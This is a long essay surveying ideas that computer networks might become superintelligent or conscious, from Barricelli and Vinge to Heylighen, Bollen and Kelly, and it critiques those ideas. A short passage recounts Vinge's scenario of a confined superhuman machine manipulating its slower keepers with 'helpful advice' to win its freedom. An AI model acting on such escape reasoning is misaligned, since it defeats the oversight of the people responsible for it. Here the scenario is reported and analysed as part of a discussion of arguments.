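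In 1953, Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian mathematician interested in genetics, used a computer to test the theory that complex organisms began when simpler ones joined together. He filled a row of 512 memory positions with numbers chosen by drawing playing cards, and gave the machine rules for copying each number to a new position in the next generation. Each copy's position depended on the number's own value and on the numbers it met. Other rules determined what happened when two different numbers landed in the same position, and these rules sometimes produced a new number, which served as a mutation.

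Barricelli hadn't put any patterns in the row, but after some generations, groups of numbers appeared that persisted and reproduced together. Some could repair damage, and others behaved as parasites, multiplying only when they had a host. Evolution then tended to stall because one kind of group took over the whole row. To keep some variety, Barricelli applied different mutation rules in different regions and exchanged sections between separate runs. In later experiments he had his numerical organisms play a simple game, and reported that their play improved somewhat.

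Dyson thinks that something similar has happened outside the laboratory ever since. Useful programs spread from machine to machine, and people build more machines to run them. He asks whether computers are helping people to reproduce, or whether people have become the means by which code reproduces. If the second is even partly true, the purposes of the Navy and the Army in 1946 explain very little about computing now, because they only provided the first machines on which code could spread, and selection among programs has shaped computing since.

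This need not be self-driven progress. Wheat has spread over much of the world because farmers found it useful, and it has evolved in the process. Nobody planned the overall result, but wheat would disappear from most fields within a few seasons if farmers stopped sowing it. Programs likewise depend on people to pay for electricity and replace broken machines. Dyson can therefore be right that no sponsor designed the digital world as a whole, while Barbrook and Cameron are right that it has always depended on people's willingness to support it.

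Barricelli's experiments also support the network forecast less than they may seem to. They have a mechanism, since it is clear how each number affects its neighbours and why groups form, but the ability that emerged was reproduction. A pattern that copies itself well may be no better than its neighbours at solving any other problem, and in 1953 the most successful patterns filled the memory. Barricelli also had to supply the rules and intervene when the process got stuck.

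### Does the trend still need the military?

Barbrook and Cameron wrote that the defence budget had directly or indirectly subsidised every generation of computers since the Korean War. This is about right for the early years, but by the 1970s defence spending was a poor explanation for the industry's growth. The federal government bought 48 per cent of American semiconductors in 1960 and 6 per cent in 1973, while total sales rose from 542 million dollars to almost 3.5 billion.

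After that the military had trouble keeping up. In 1979 the Defense Department started a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons, because commercial manufacturers had lost interest in its small and demanding orders. The cost began at about 200 million dollars and was approaching a billion by 1988. Intel, which was preparing a chip with more than a million transistors for the commercial market, declined to take part, partly because it feared security restrictions. Slomovic judges that the military chips were a logical extension of what companies were already doing. The chip industry had grown up around military demand, but it did well after it stopped depending on it.

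Bell Laboratories developed the transistor because it wanted better switches for telephone exchanges. Its managers were so afraid the military would classify the device that they told the military only a week before they told the public. Slomovic doubts we can know whether the industry would have developed without government spending, because military needs encouraged new chips, and new chips suggested further uses to both civilians and soldiers. She does find it tempting to conclude that the spending brought the industry forward by a few years at most.

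Suppose the spending did bring everything forward by four years, and that the amount of computing doubles every two years. Without the spending, there would have been a quarter as much computing at any given date, but it would have grown at the same rate. The wartime origins might then explain when the growth began, but they would be little help in predicting where it will lead.

The federal government also wanted machines for administration. *Computing the American Way* traces this demand back to the 1930s, when the New Deal greatly expanded what the government had to keep track of. Barbrook goes back further, to the census of the 1890s and the tabulating machines of Herman Hollerith, whose company was the precursor of IBM. These customers would have needed faster machines even in peacetime, though they might not have paid as much as was spent on SAGE.

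Progress didn't become self-driven when the customers changed, because commercial growth also depends on purchases. Chip manufacturers have a steep learning curve, which means that their costs fall quickly as they gain experience. Suppose the cost of a chip falls by 20 per cent every time the total number ever made doubles. After ten doublings, when that total is about a thousand times larger, a chip costs about 11 per cent of what it did at first. Under this rule, the cost depends on how many chips manufacturers have made, not on how much time has passed, so it stops falling if customers stop buying. Research and better designs also lower costs, but companies have to pay for those, and mostly do so because they expect sales.

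A defender of the forecast can accept all of this and argue that the military history supports the forecast. Two hostile states may both prefer that neither build a powerful new machine, while each fears that the other will build one secretly. If being the only one without it is the worst outcome, both will build. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and American strategists used similar reasoning to justify a growing stock of nuclear weapons. Progress would then come from human decisions, as Barbrook and Cameron insist, but no single decision-maker could safely end it. Vinge made such competition central to his case in 1993.

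The early history supports this in part. Whirlwind survived the Navy's cost-cutting only because the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb. But Britain, which had Colossus and the first stored-program computer, lost its lead despite the rivalry because its indebted government couldn't afford to keep it. Rivals also pay for what they think will help them win, which isn't necessarily more general intelligence. In the 1960s, for example, the American armed services wanted chips that could survive heat and radiation. And the government's share of the market fell steeply between 1960 and 1973, during the Cold War, so rivalry can't have driven most of the growth in those years.

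The history refutes the strict claim that progress in computing drives itself. The Navy could have ended Whirlwind in 1951, and chip makers would have had almost no customers in 1963 if NASA and the Air Force had waited for a proven product. The history is consistent with a weaker claim, that so many companies and governments now have their own reasons to pay for computing that its growth is unlikely to stop soon. This is momentum in Hughes's sense, and the National Research Council uses the same word for what federal money gave the computer industry. Private companies pay for most computing today, and a critic who expects the growth to end has to explain why they and the governments that compete alongside them would stop paying at about the same time.

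## Vinge's 1993 paper on computer networks that "wake up"

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He combined earlier writers' expectation that a network would become a brain with Cold War strategists' assumption that a rival would build whatever they didn't.

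### Four routes and one trend

Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they would count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might improve the human brain.

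Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, still called the range of projects that might succeed one of the strongest arguments for his forecast. If each of the four routes had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴). But by Vinge's own account, the three non-biological routes depend largely on better hardware, so a single obstacle could block all three. Having more routes also doesn't make any one of them more likely to succeed, so the network's chance would still be 30 per cent.

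Vinge based his forecast largely on computer hardware, which had improved along what he called an amazingly steady curve. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Predicting when computers will match the human brain requires knowing how far behind they are, and experts in 1992 disagreed about that by a factor of ten million. At a workshop held that year by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could mean computers were short by a factor of ten billion. If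 computing power doubles every two years, closing the smaller gap would take about 20 years, until 2012, and closing the larger one about 66, until 2058. Most participants expected computers to match the brain's power in ten to forty years. Vinge added that developing the software would probably involve many false starts, so thinking machines would need hardware well beyond the brain's.

He expected events to move very fast after that. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge compared the change to the rise of humans among the animals, and thought the world might be unrecognisable within a month or two, or even a day or two. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, rejects the idea of such an explosion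 in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008). He expects machines to become more intelligent than people, but thinks that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, and that exponential growth always runs into limits on matter, energy and time.

### The argument from competition

Vinge thought that if a singularity was possible, it would happen, even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

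This argument works well for ordinary automation, since a company that refuses to use better design software will lose orders to one that uses it. But for the last step, it conflicts with Vinge's belief that nobody would control the result. He wrote that a superhuman machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also thought its builders could not keep it locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over what would feel like years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with some "helpful advice" that would also lead to freedom.

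If Vinge was right about that, the first country to build such a machine would gain nothing over its rivals. States would not face a prisoner's dilemma, because being the only one to build the machine would be as disastrous as losing the race to build it. A government that knew this would have no reason to build one, and Vinge had supposed that governments would know.

His paper suggests a reply. He expected the decisive advance to surprise even the researchers who made it, because they would think they were only adjusting some parameters. If every step is profitable and nobody can tell which is the last, rivals may take the last one without choosing to. A sympathetic reader might consider this the version worth taking seriously, but it relies on ignorance as well as competition. Better warning signs would weaken it, as would restraint by the few companies able to take the step.

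Competition is also an odd explanation for a network waking up. Nobody owns the internet, so no government or company would get ahead of its rivals by making the whole of it intelligent. Competition could still lead them to buy more cables and faster computers, but these would wake the network only if hardware were all it needed.

### How he could have been wrong

Vinge described what people would see if the singularity was not coming. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing new hardware. The world would have some very powerful machines but no way to improve them, and nothing would ever "wake up." He thought people would probably remember this period as a golden age.

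Vinge returned to this possibility several times. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) proposed a half-joking law that software's usefulness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Making hardware a million times better would be just twice as useful as making it a thousand times better. The symptoms would include large software projects failing and customers losing interest in faster machines. The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen*, a summary of a later talk, describes a grimmer version in which some large automation projects fail catastrophically, hardware development eventually lags and nobody achieves strong AI.

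Hardware performance did not level off. Single processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s, mainly because they overheated, but manufacturers put more of them on each chip and operators filled data centres with chips. By 2010 the largest machines were performing more than 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Vinge judged that hardware was still on track. He deserves credit for naming a result that would have counted against him, and for passing that test. But it tested only the hardware trend, which could have continued without any network waking up.

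### What would make a network wake

Vinge treated networks and close human–computer interfaces as forms of *intelligence amplification*, which means adding to human intelligence instead of building a mind from nothing. He expected amplification to be much easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing people. One of the research projects he recommended was using the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He wrote that progress on this was the fastest of any on his list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

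Vinge gave his reasons in only a few sentences. Connectivity, bandwidth, the size of archives and the speed of computers were increasing, and the network included millions of intelligent people. His one example was USENET, a worldwide system of online discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of the day would collapse under their own complexity if their administrators couldn't turn to the USENET "group mind" for help.

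USENET did help in a modest way. An administrator whose system kept crashing could describe the fault to thousands of others, one of whom might have seen it before. If each reader has a chance p of knowing the answer, the chance that at least one of n readers knows it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When one person in a thousand knows, a thousand readers give a 63 per cent chance of an answer and five thousand give more than 99 per cent. The network was therefore very good at finding an answer that somebody already had, but when nobody knows, p is zero and extra readers don't help. Discussion groups do sometimes work out a solution that no member had at the start, but that depends on how they divide up the problem and check one another's guesses, which Vinge did not discuss.

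Everything else on his list is a quantity. Elsewhere in the paper he explains why quantity might not be enough. He called a mind like ours that simply ran faster weakly superhuman. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach a single human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. He added that it might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. The same doubt applies to a faster network with a larger archive until someone explains how to rewire it.

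Vinge suggested that small teams working together over an office network could have something like rules of order, which would keep the group on its subject and separate each member's expertise from their ego. He proposed nothing similar for the internet, and even took its anarchy as evidence of its potential. He compared the internet to the biologist Lynn Margulis's picture of all life on earth as a processor of data. But living things reproduce and compete, so natural selection preserves the arrangements that work, and Vinge named no process that would do this for a network.

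The magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), omits USENET and the clause about the internet reaching the Singularity first, perhaps just to save space, but keeps the four growing quantities.

Fifteen years later, Vinge's *Signs of the singularity* (2008) split the network route into two scenarios. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes his definitions. In the Internet scenario, humanity and its networks, computers and databases become "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being". In the Digital Gaia scenario, the network of tiny processors built into everyday objects becomes that effective.

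These definitions describe an outcome but not how it would come about. They also make the outcome partly a matter of opinion, as Vinge realised. In the IEEE Spectrum version of his essay, he grants that the Internet scenario is the most likely to leave people arguing over whether it has happened. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny, because ordinary objects would start behaving strangely. In 2010 he added that the human side of the network can't grow beyond a few billion people, while the machine side can grow much further. If so, any large increase in the network's ability will eventually have to come from the machines.

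### Is the internet conscious?

A network that wakes up might become conscious, begin to pursue goals, or solve problems better than people do. Only superhuman problem-solving would make it a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but much of the public discussion has been about consciousness.

In Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012), the neuroscientist Christof Koch estimates that the internet has about 10¹⁸ transistors, based on several billion computers with hundreds of millions of transistors each. A human brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Koch said that the internet could in principle be conscious, and that it might "feel like something" to be the internet even now. In a 2013 Wired interview, which Carvalho quotes on a mailing list for web developers, Koch raised the count to 10¹⁹. He also said that whether the internet is conscious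 depends on how integrated it is, since its computers switch rapidly between connections, whereas the parts of a brain are always connected.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett told Slate that the internet was the right kind of stuff for a planetary mind but very unlikely to be conscious. The connections in a brain are organised for specific purposes, and he thought a network designed for quite different purposes was unlikely to have the right structure by chance. The physicist Sean Carroll agreed that the internet might have enough computing capacity, but he saw nothing on it comparable to the millions of generations of natural selection that shaped real brains. Their shared objection, that nobody has identified a process to organise the parts, also applies to Vinge's paper.

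Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed and Koch prefers, gives a more exact reason for doubt. It equates consciousness with the information that a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately, and measures it as Φ (phi). In IEEE Spectrum, Koch and Tononi give the example of a camera sensor made of a million light detectors, each either on or off. The sensor has 2 to the power of a million possible states, but each detector works alone, so separating them would lose nothing and Φ for the sensor is zero. A high Φ requires parts that do different jobs and influence one another along many paths. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is a powerful computer, but its modules hardly interact, and damage to it leaves consciousness largely unaffected.

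Nobody can calculate Φ for the internet, because the calculation is feasible only for very simple systems. But the internet looks more like the cerebellum than the rest of the brain, since most of its processing happens inside separate computers that exchange results. In the abstract for his talk *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, Koch says that on this theory conventional computers will experience nothing, even if they can simulate human behaviour. Human-level consciousness would need hardware whose physical structure is closer to a brain's. Tononi and Koch (2015) also conclude that aggregates, such as groups of people, are not conscious.

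Vinge's network includes its users as well as the computers. Tononi holds that when one integrated system lies inside another, only the one that integrates the most information is conscious. On this view, if the whole network became conscious, the people in it would stop being conscious.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks this consequence counts against Tononi. He points out that in a large enough election, one extra postal ballot could make every voter lose consciousness without anyone noticing. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel 2015) argues that groups can be conscious after all. Materialism here is the view that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. Schwitzgebel imagines intelligent squid whose thinking is spread over a thousand detachable limbs that communicate by light, and mammoths with millions of insects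 in their heads where we have neurons. Both talk and behave much as people do, so he thinks a materialist should accept that they are conscious. If they are, something can be conscious even when there are gaps between its parts or the parts are animals.

Most materialists also think rabbits are conscious, so on their view consciousness doesn't require great intelligence. The United States takes in resources, responds to its surroundings and issues reports on its own condition. Schwitzgebel concludes that if materialism is true, the country is probably conscious too. In a 2012 post about the draft, he leaves open whether to accept this or give up materialism. Kammerer's *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) proposes a principle meant to exclude such cases. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel replies that the principle looks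 ad hoc and may not exclude every existing group.

Schwitzgebel may be right that a country could be conscious, but this would help Vinge little. The argument requires only that the United States be a "rather dumb" entity, about as far from superintelligence as a rabbit is. It also relies on the country's organisation. The United States has a government that can speak and act for it, but the internet only carries statements made by its users.

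### Goals and problem-solving

A network can pursue a goal without being conscious. When a cable breaks, the internet's routers send traffic another way so that the data still arrives. Engineers chose that goal and wrote the rules for reaching it. Koch pointed out to Slate that the internet didn't evolve in a struggle for survival, so it may have none of our survival instincts. Vinge's 2010 notes paraphrase the novelist David Brin, who expected computers to provide processing power while people kept providing desires and aims. A network like that could become extremely capable and still leave people in charge, which would be very different from the post-human era Vinge predicted.

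Ability is also separate from consciousness. In 2008 Koch and Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by showing it a picture and asking it to describe concisely what was happening. No machine came close at the time. AI models now do this routinely, yet by Koch's own account the conventional computers they run on experience nothing.

Researchers could at least measure whether a network solves problems better than people, provided they say which people. In 2005 Vinge called humanity as a whole already "a greater-than-human source of wisdom". By that standard, the universities and libraries of 1800 were superhuman, and a network doesn't have to wake up to qualify. It would be more useful to compare how well the same people solve the same problem with and without the network, and to test whether the difference keeps growing as the network does. Vinge offered no evidence of that kind.

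### Bostrom's repair

In the second chapter of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considers the objection that machine intelligence is so hard to build deliberately that it won't appear on the internet by accident. He replies that it needn't be an accident. Many people might spend years improving the network, with better search, filtering and data representation, more capable software agents, and better rules for how those agents interact. The network might then have everything a superintelligence needs except one crucial ingredient, and could become superintelligent very quickly once somebody added it.

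This is much more plausible than Vinge's version, because engineers do the organising, but it makes the network less important. If the missing ingredient is a learning algorithm, its inventors could run it in a private data centre on a copy of the web's text and get an intelligent machine without using the world's other computers. Bostrom notes that the scenario merges with the ordinary route of developing artificial intelligence. To keep the network route separate, a defender would have to show that the connections themselves do the learning, as writers on the global brain have tried to do.

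The network could still speed up events. A program built by one laboratory might spread to connected computers around the world and start using them within hours. Vinge may have had something like this in mind when he wrote that, with networking widespread enough, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". In that case, the network would only have spread an intelligence that the laboratory had created.

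### The forecast in late 2026

Vinge believed that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years of his 1993 paper, but it had not arrived when that period ended in March 2023. The paper also gives an outer limit of 2030, which is about four years away.

Much of what he expected along the way has happened. Hardware kept improving, and people can use the network from almost anywhere, as he had recommended when most users had to sit at a desk. He predicted that automation would take over increasingly high-level work, and language models now write software and help with scientific research. AI companies also use them to help develop the next models. This is at least the beginning of the process Good described, although people still direct it. Experts do not agree that any existing system greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, but taking 2030 seriously in 1993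 was more accurate than dismissing the whole idea.

Progress in AI came mostly from engineers training particular models, another of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. The internet helped by supplying an enormous amount of text for language models to learn from, and Vinge was right that the size of the archive would matter. But a trained model keeps most of its abilities on an offline computer, so those abilities don't belong to the network. If a laboratory builds a superintelligence before the end of 2030, Vinge's dates will have been right. That system would support his claim about networks only if its superhuman ability disappeared when someone disconnected its parts.

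## The global brain, a web that learns from its users

Vinge did not explain what process would organise a network. In the mid-1990s, Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher in cybernetics (the study of how systems regulate themselves), and his doctoral student Johan Bollen tried to supply one. Heylighen wrote in *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* that none of the earlier proposals he had read was very clear on how a network would learn, think, solve problems or discover new concepts.

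Gregory Stock's *Metaman* (1993), one of many such proposals, described humans and machines merging into a global superorganism, a large organism made up of smaller ones, like a beehive. In a later historical review, Heylighen distinguishes three groups of writers: those who pictured society as an organism, those like Wells who wanted a universal store of knowledge, and those like Teilhard who expected a new level of consciousness.

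In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) kept the picture of society as an organism with communication channels for nerves, but used it as the starting point for a design.

### From links to thoughts

On an ordinary web page, the author chooses the links, and they stay the same however many people follow them. In a brain, connections between nerve cells that are active together tend to grow stronger, a principle known as Hebb's rule. Heylighen and Bollen wanted web links to work the same way, growing stronger when people followed them and weaker when they didn't. If readers often went from page A to page B and then to page C, the system would also try out a direct link from A to C, and one back from B to A. Readers would then use the new links or ignore them, which is a form of variation and selection. Carroll later said the internet lacked such a process.

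The second stage was meant to resemble thinking. In a method called spreading activation, a search gives some starting pages a score, and each page passes part of its score along its links. A page that receives scores from several directions adds them up. Heylighen and Bollen imagine someone whose dog keeps licking a mirror. No document mentions this, but "dog" has a link to "animal", "mirror" to "glass" and "licking" to "touching". Suppose each starting word has a score of 1 and every link passes on half. A page about animals touching glass then receives 0.25 by each of the three routes, for a total of 0.75, while a page only about animals receives 0.25. Small programs called software agents would carry such searches between computers, with a limited supply of activation so that they didn't swamp the network.

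In the third stage, the web would discover facts that nobody had written down. For example, it might find that most dogs recorded as licking mirrors also had a certain nervous disease, and infer that the licking was a symptom. It would also identify gaps in its knowledge and send questions to the people most likely to fill them. Eventually, perhaps through implants, thoughts would pass between people and the web so easily that people's brains would become parts of a single larger one.

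Heylighen and Bollen worked out these stages in very uneven detail. They gave exact rules for the first, and the second already ran on single computers. For the third, they listed techniques such as statistical analysis and genetic algorithms but admitted that nobody had combined them. Yet the forecast depends most on the third stage. They said spreading agents could answer practically any question that already has an answer somewhere. That would be a far better version of what USENET did for its administrators, but going beyond what the members know requires discovery.

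### The experiment with 150 nouns

In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, Bollen and Heylighen (1996) tested the first stage on the public. They took the 150 most frequent nouns in a standard collection of English texts and gave each noun its own page. The about 22,500 possible links between pages all began with tiny random strengths. Each page showed its noun and the ten nouns most strongly linked from it. Visitors picked the one that seemed most closely associated with the page's noun, which opened the page for the noun they had picked.

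A link earned a reward of 1 each time somebody followed it. When a visitor went from one noun to a second and then to a third, the direct link from the first to the third earned 0.5. In the second of two experiments, the link in the reverse direction also earned 0.3. According to Bollen and Heylighen's *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web*, every link's strength started below 0.01, so one visitor could make a large difference.

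Suppose the first visitor to the second experiment goes from *mind* to *fact* and then to *knowledge*. With made-up starting strengths in the right range, the update looks like this:

| Link | Before | Reward | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mind → fact | 0.004 | 1 (followed) | 1.004 |
| fact → knowledge | 0.006 | 1 (followed) | 1.006 |
| mind → knowledge | 0.002 | 0.5 (two-step path) | 0.502 |
| fact → mind | 0.003 | 0.3 (reverse) | 0.303 |
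| knowledge → fact | 0.005 | 0.3 (reverse) | 0.305 |

Every other link from *mind* is still below 0.01, so *knowledge* is now second on that list, even if it began in hundredth place, where hardly anyone would have seen it. If the next visitor to *mind* picks *knowledge*, its strength rises to 1.502 and it overtakes *fact*.

In the real experiment, the list for *mind* began with *table*, *order* and *figure*. After 600 selections across the whole network, an average of only four per noun, it began with *thought*, *idea* and *research*. After 4,200 it began with *thought*, *idea* and *knowledge*. Each experiment attracted more than 600 people, who followed about ten links apiece, and the networks were fairly well organised after 2,500 selections. Although the rules dealt only with single links, groups of related words formed. One contained *century*, *day*, *evening* and *week*, and another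 *authority*, *control*, *power* and *influence*. The system suggested at least six of the twenty strongest links before people started choosing them.

The first experiment had a serious flaw. Nearly all paths led into one group of closely linked nouns, so the nouns outside it had few visitors and their links changed little. The reverse rewards helped, because every strong link into the group now produced a weaker one leading out. The two experiments ended with word families that overlapped by 76 per cent, despite different visitors and random starts. Bollen and Heylighen warn, however, that two runs are too few to prove the process stable.

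They later wrote a program that imitated a visitor with a fixed set of associations, and had it train twenty networks separately for 3,000 steps each. On average, the networks had a correlation of 0.79 with one another and 0.82 with the program's associations. The rules can therefore recover a pattern of associations quite accurately from a user whose associations stay the same. Nobody in the original experiments was searching for anything, so those experiments couldn't show whether the links would help people find information.

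Stuff's *The Internet and the brain* quotes the AI researcher Mark Humphrys, who dismissed simple comparisons of the web with a brain as "vague and unconvincing analogies". This is a reasonable complaint about much of the earlier writing, but Bollen and Heylighen had a real mechanism. Nobody designed the final list for *mind*, and no single visitor built more than a small part of the network. The result was modest, since almost any English speaker could have said that *mind* goes with *thought*. On a web of specialist documents, though, the same rules might have connected facts that no one person knew.

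### Kevin Kelly and the Machine

Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor whose view of markets Barbrook and Cameron had attacked, wrote a popular version of the global brain idea. In *We Are the Web*, Kelly (2005) treated the internet, all the devices on it and the people using them as one planet-sized computer, which he called the Machine. He counted a billion personal computers with a billion transistors each. He put the links between web pages at a trillion, about a hundredth of the number of connections in a human brain, and added that the Machine, unlike a brain, was doubling in size every few years.

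These totals have the same weakness as Koch's transistor count, because they leave out how the parts are organised. Kelly also wrote that each click taught the Machine what people thought important, and that each caption on a photo-sharing site taught it to name images. This resembles Heylighen and Bollen's mechanism, except that Kelly wrote as if it already worked across the whole web. Following an ordinary link does not change the link, which was why Bollen and Heylighen wanted to change the web's software. A system can learn from a click only if somebody records it and has a program that uses the record. Google and Amazon did both, so the learning happened in their systems.

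Kelly was right that people would come to depend on the web as a memory. He also expected it to eliminate viruses and stop attacks the moment they were launched by 2015, but it did neither. The introduction to a newspaper reprint, *Unto us the Machine is born* (2005), made him sound bolder by predicting that an artificial consciousness would kill off the internet as we know it by 2015, a claim that is not in the *Wired* text.

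Steve Talbott, a critic of computer culture, replied in his newsletter NetFuture (2005) that he feared people would mistake their own descent for the ascent of the machine. If people begin to think more mechanically, a machine can seem to reach their level without improving. This would be hard to test, but it is a useful warning about Kelly's prediction that many people cut off from the Machine would feel as if they'd had a lobotomy. People could come to depend on the Machine that much without it becoming more intelligent.

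Kelly then tried to make the idea testable. His blog post *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, which Make's *Global SuperOrganism* (2008) recommended as "a nice essay to freak you out", sets out four levels that he thought the network would pass through:

| Level | What Kelly expected to see |
|---|---|
| Manufactured | The network keeps growing, and its energy use per kilogram approaches that of a living thing |
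| Autonomous | Traffic on the network regulates itself more |
| Smart | The network learns more languages, answers more questions, handles more money and becomes harder to turn off |
| Conscious | The network develops a map of itself, which helps to control it |

Kelly suspected that the network had passed the first two levels and was entering the third. Most of his predictions for the third level came true, but anyone who expected Google and Amazon to prosper would have made much the same ones. He describes the big internet companies as one animal that seeks energy and money, but managers at those companies decided to build the power plants. The fourth level is a better test, because ordinary business success doesn't lead anyone to expect a network with a map of itself. Kelly even suggested disturbing the map to see whether the rest of the network reacted, but nobody has reported finding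 such a map.

### What Kelly changed his mind about

Kelly (2014), in *Technium Unbound*, still thought people were living inside a superorganism of their own making. Three years later, in an essay against what he called the myth of superhuman AI, Kelly (2017) argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He thought engineering always involves trade-offs, so no single machine would do everything better than people. Even a brilliant machine would have to wait for experiments, because thinking about a cell doesn't speed up its metabolism. He expected AI to be "extra-human", outside our experience but not necessarily above it.

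He had already written in 2008 that the network's intelligence would be unlike ours. But in 2005 he had compared the Machine with a brain by counting transistors and links, and said that it had passed Kurzweil's threshold for potential intelligence. In 2017 he rejected ranking minds on one scale, and said that only the resources going into AI were growing exponentially. Transistors are one of those resources, so if he was right in 2017, his 2005 count showed very little about the Machine's intelligence.

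*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, rejects Kelly's argument and treats it as almost certain that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence. One intelligence can be superior to another even if intelligence has many dimensions. If one athlete runs faster, jumps higher and throws further than another, we can say who is better without a combined score, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't need one either. Kelly's point about trade-offs is stronger because it concerns what engineers can build, but it looks weaker than it did in 2017, now that a single language model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions.

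These models have impressed Kelly himself. Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994* quotes him as calling neural networks "the prime example" of the decentralised, bottom-up systems he had written about. He has a point, because nobody sets a model's connections by hand, but a company chooses the training data and decides what the model should learn to do. In October 2026 he imagined the world in fifty years. The opening lines, reproduced in RSS Parrot's *The Technium*, describe mostly invisible AI, which he considers likelier than "one huge AI in the sky". He has largely replaced his idea of a single Machine with one of many kinds of mind.

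### Who sets the goals

Bollen and Heylighen noted in 1996 that nervous systems guide behaviour, whereas the web only stored information. An animal acts, sees what happens and corrects itself. Their learning rules reproduced only part of this process, because they rewarded a link whether or not its destination was useful. For the real web, they suggested withholding the reward when a reader went straight back. Even then, the network would only rearrange its links, with no aims of its own and no way to pursue them.

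Their answer was that software agents would act on behalf of users, roughly as AI agents now can. Heylighen, in *The Global Superorganism* (2007), also argued that organisms work through decentralised processes. He gives the market as an example of distributed control, and expects the network eventually to make decisions and initiate actions. Markets coordinate people without a central planner, as the cotton merchants showed, but the merchants brought their own goals to the exchange. An agent that searches on a user's behalf also gets its goal from that user, so people would still supply the aims, as the novelist David Brin expected.

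Users' goals also conflict, as do those of website owners. Heylighen and Bollen replied that knowledge, unlike land or oil, doesn't run out when people share it. They hoped that very small automatic payments would reward authors while making knowledge almost free, and that people would contribute because only contributors would benefit from the network. They made an exception for information that controls access to something scarce.

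That exception is very large. Even in their experiment, each page had only ten places on its first list, and visitors didn't ask to see more about three-quarters of the time. A place on such a list brings a shop customers. Anyone who ran a program that clicked a thousand times would take the place of a rival whose link has a strength of 500. Heylighen and Bollen expected businesses to attract readers by making their pages as useful as possible. Many did, but others found it cheaper to manipulate the rankings. Heylighen and Bollen did warn that huge obstacles remained to reconciling everyone's interests, and declined to predict the result.

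Another common worry is that a superorganism would reduce people to cells. Heylighen replies that this relies on an outdated view of organisms as rigid machines. He argues that self-organising systems depend on varied parts that interact freely, so a global brain would need people to stay different from one another. That may be true of a global brain that works well, but the companies running the network might not want one.

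### When crowds are wrong together

In his essay *Digital Maoism* (2006), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked the belief that crowds are wise. He worried about Wikipedia and about sites that ranked other people's work by popularity, where nobody in particular was responsible for the result. He thought crowds could be useful, and that they do best when someone else sets the question, a simple result such as a price can show how good the answer is, and individuals check the quality of the information.

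The rules for the 150 nouns met few of those conditions and didn't need to, because no association with a word like *mind* is wrong. Medical questions, however, can have wrong answers. If most readers of a page about colds went on to a page about antibiotics, the link between them would become very strong, although antibiotics don't cure colds, and more readers would strengthen it further. Large numbers cancel out mistakes only if people make different ones, and a list that puts the popular choice at the top encourages readers to repeat each other's mistakes.

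Bollen and Heylighen had answered a similar criticism ten years earlier. They said that the author's own links would stay in place, and that learned links competed only with others from the same document. A page on an obscure subject would mostly attract people who knew about it, and as a group they might know more than the author. This is a good answer for obscure subjects, but it is weaker for colds, because a page about such a common illness would also attract many people with no special knowledge of it.

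Psychologists have measured some of this in small groups. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for over 40 per cent of the differences in performance. This factor was only weakly correlated with the average intelligence of a group's members or its cleverest member's intelligence. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading other people's feelings and took more equal turns speaking.

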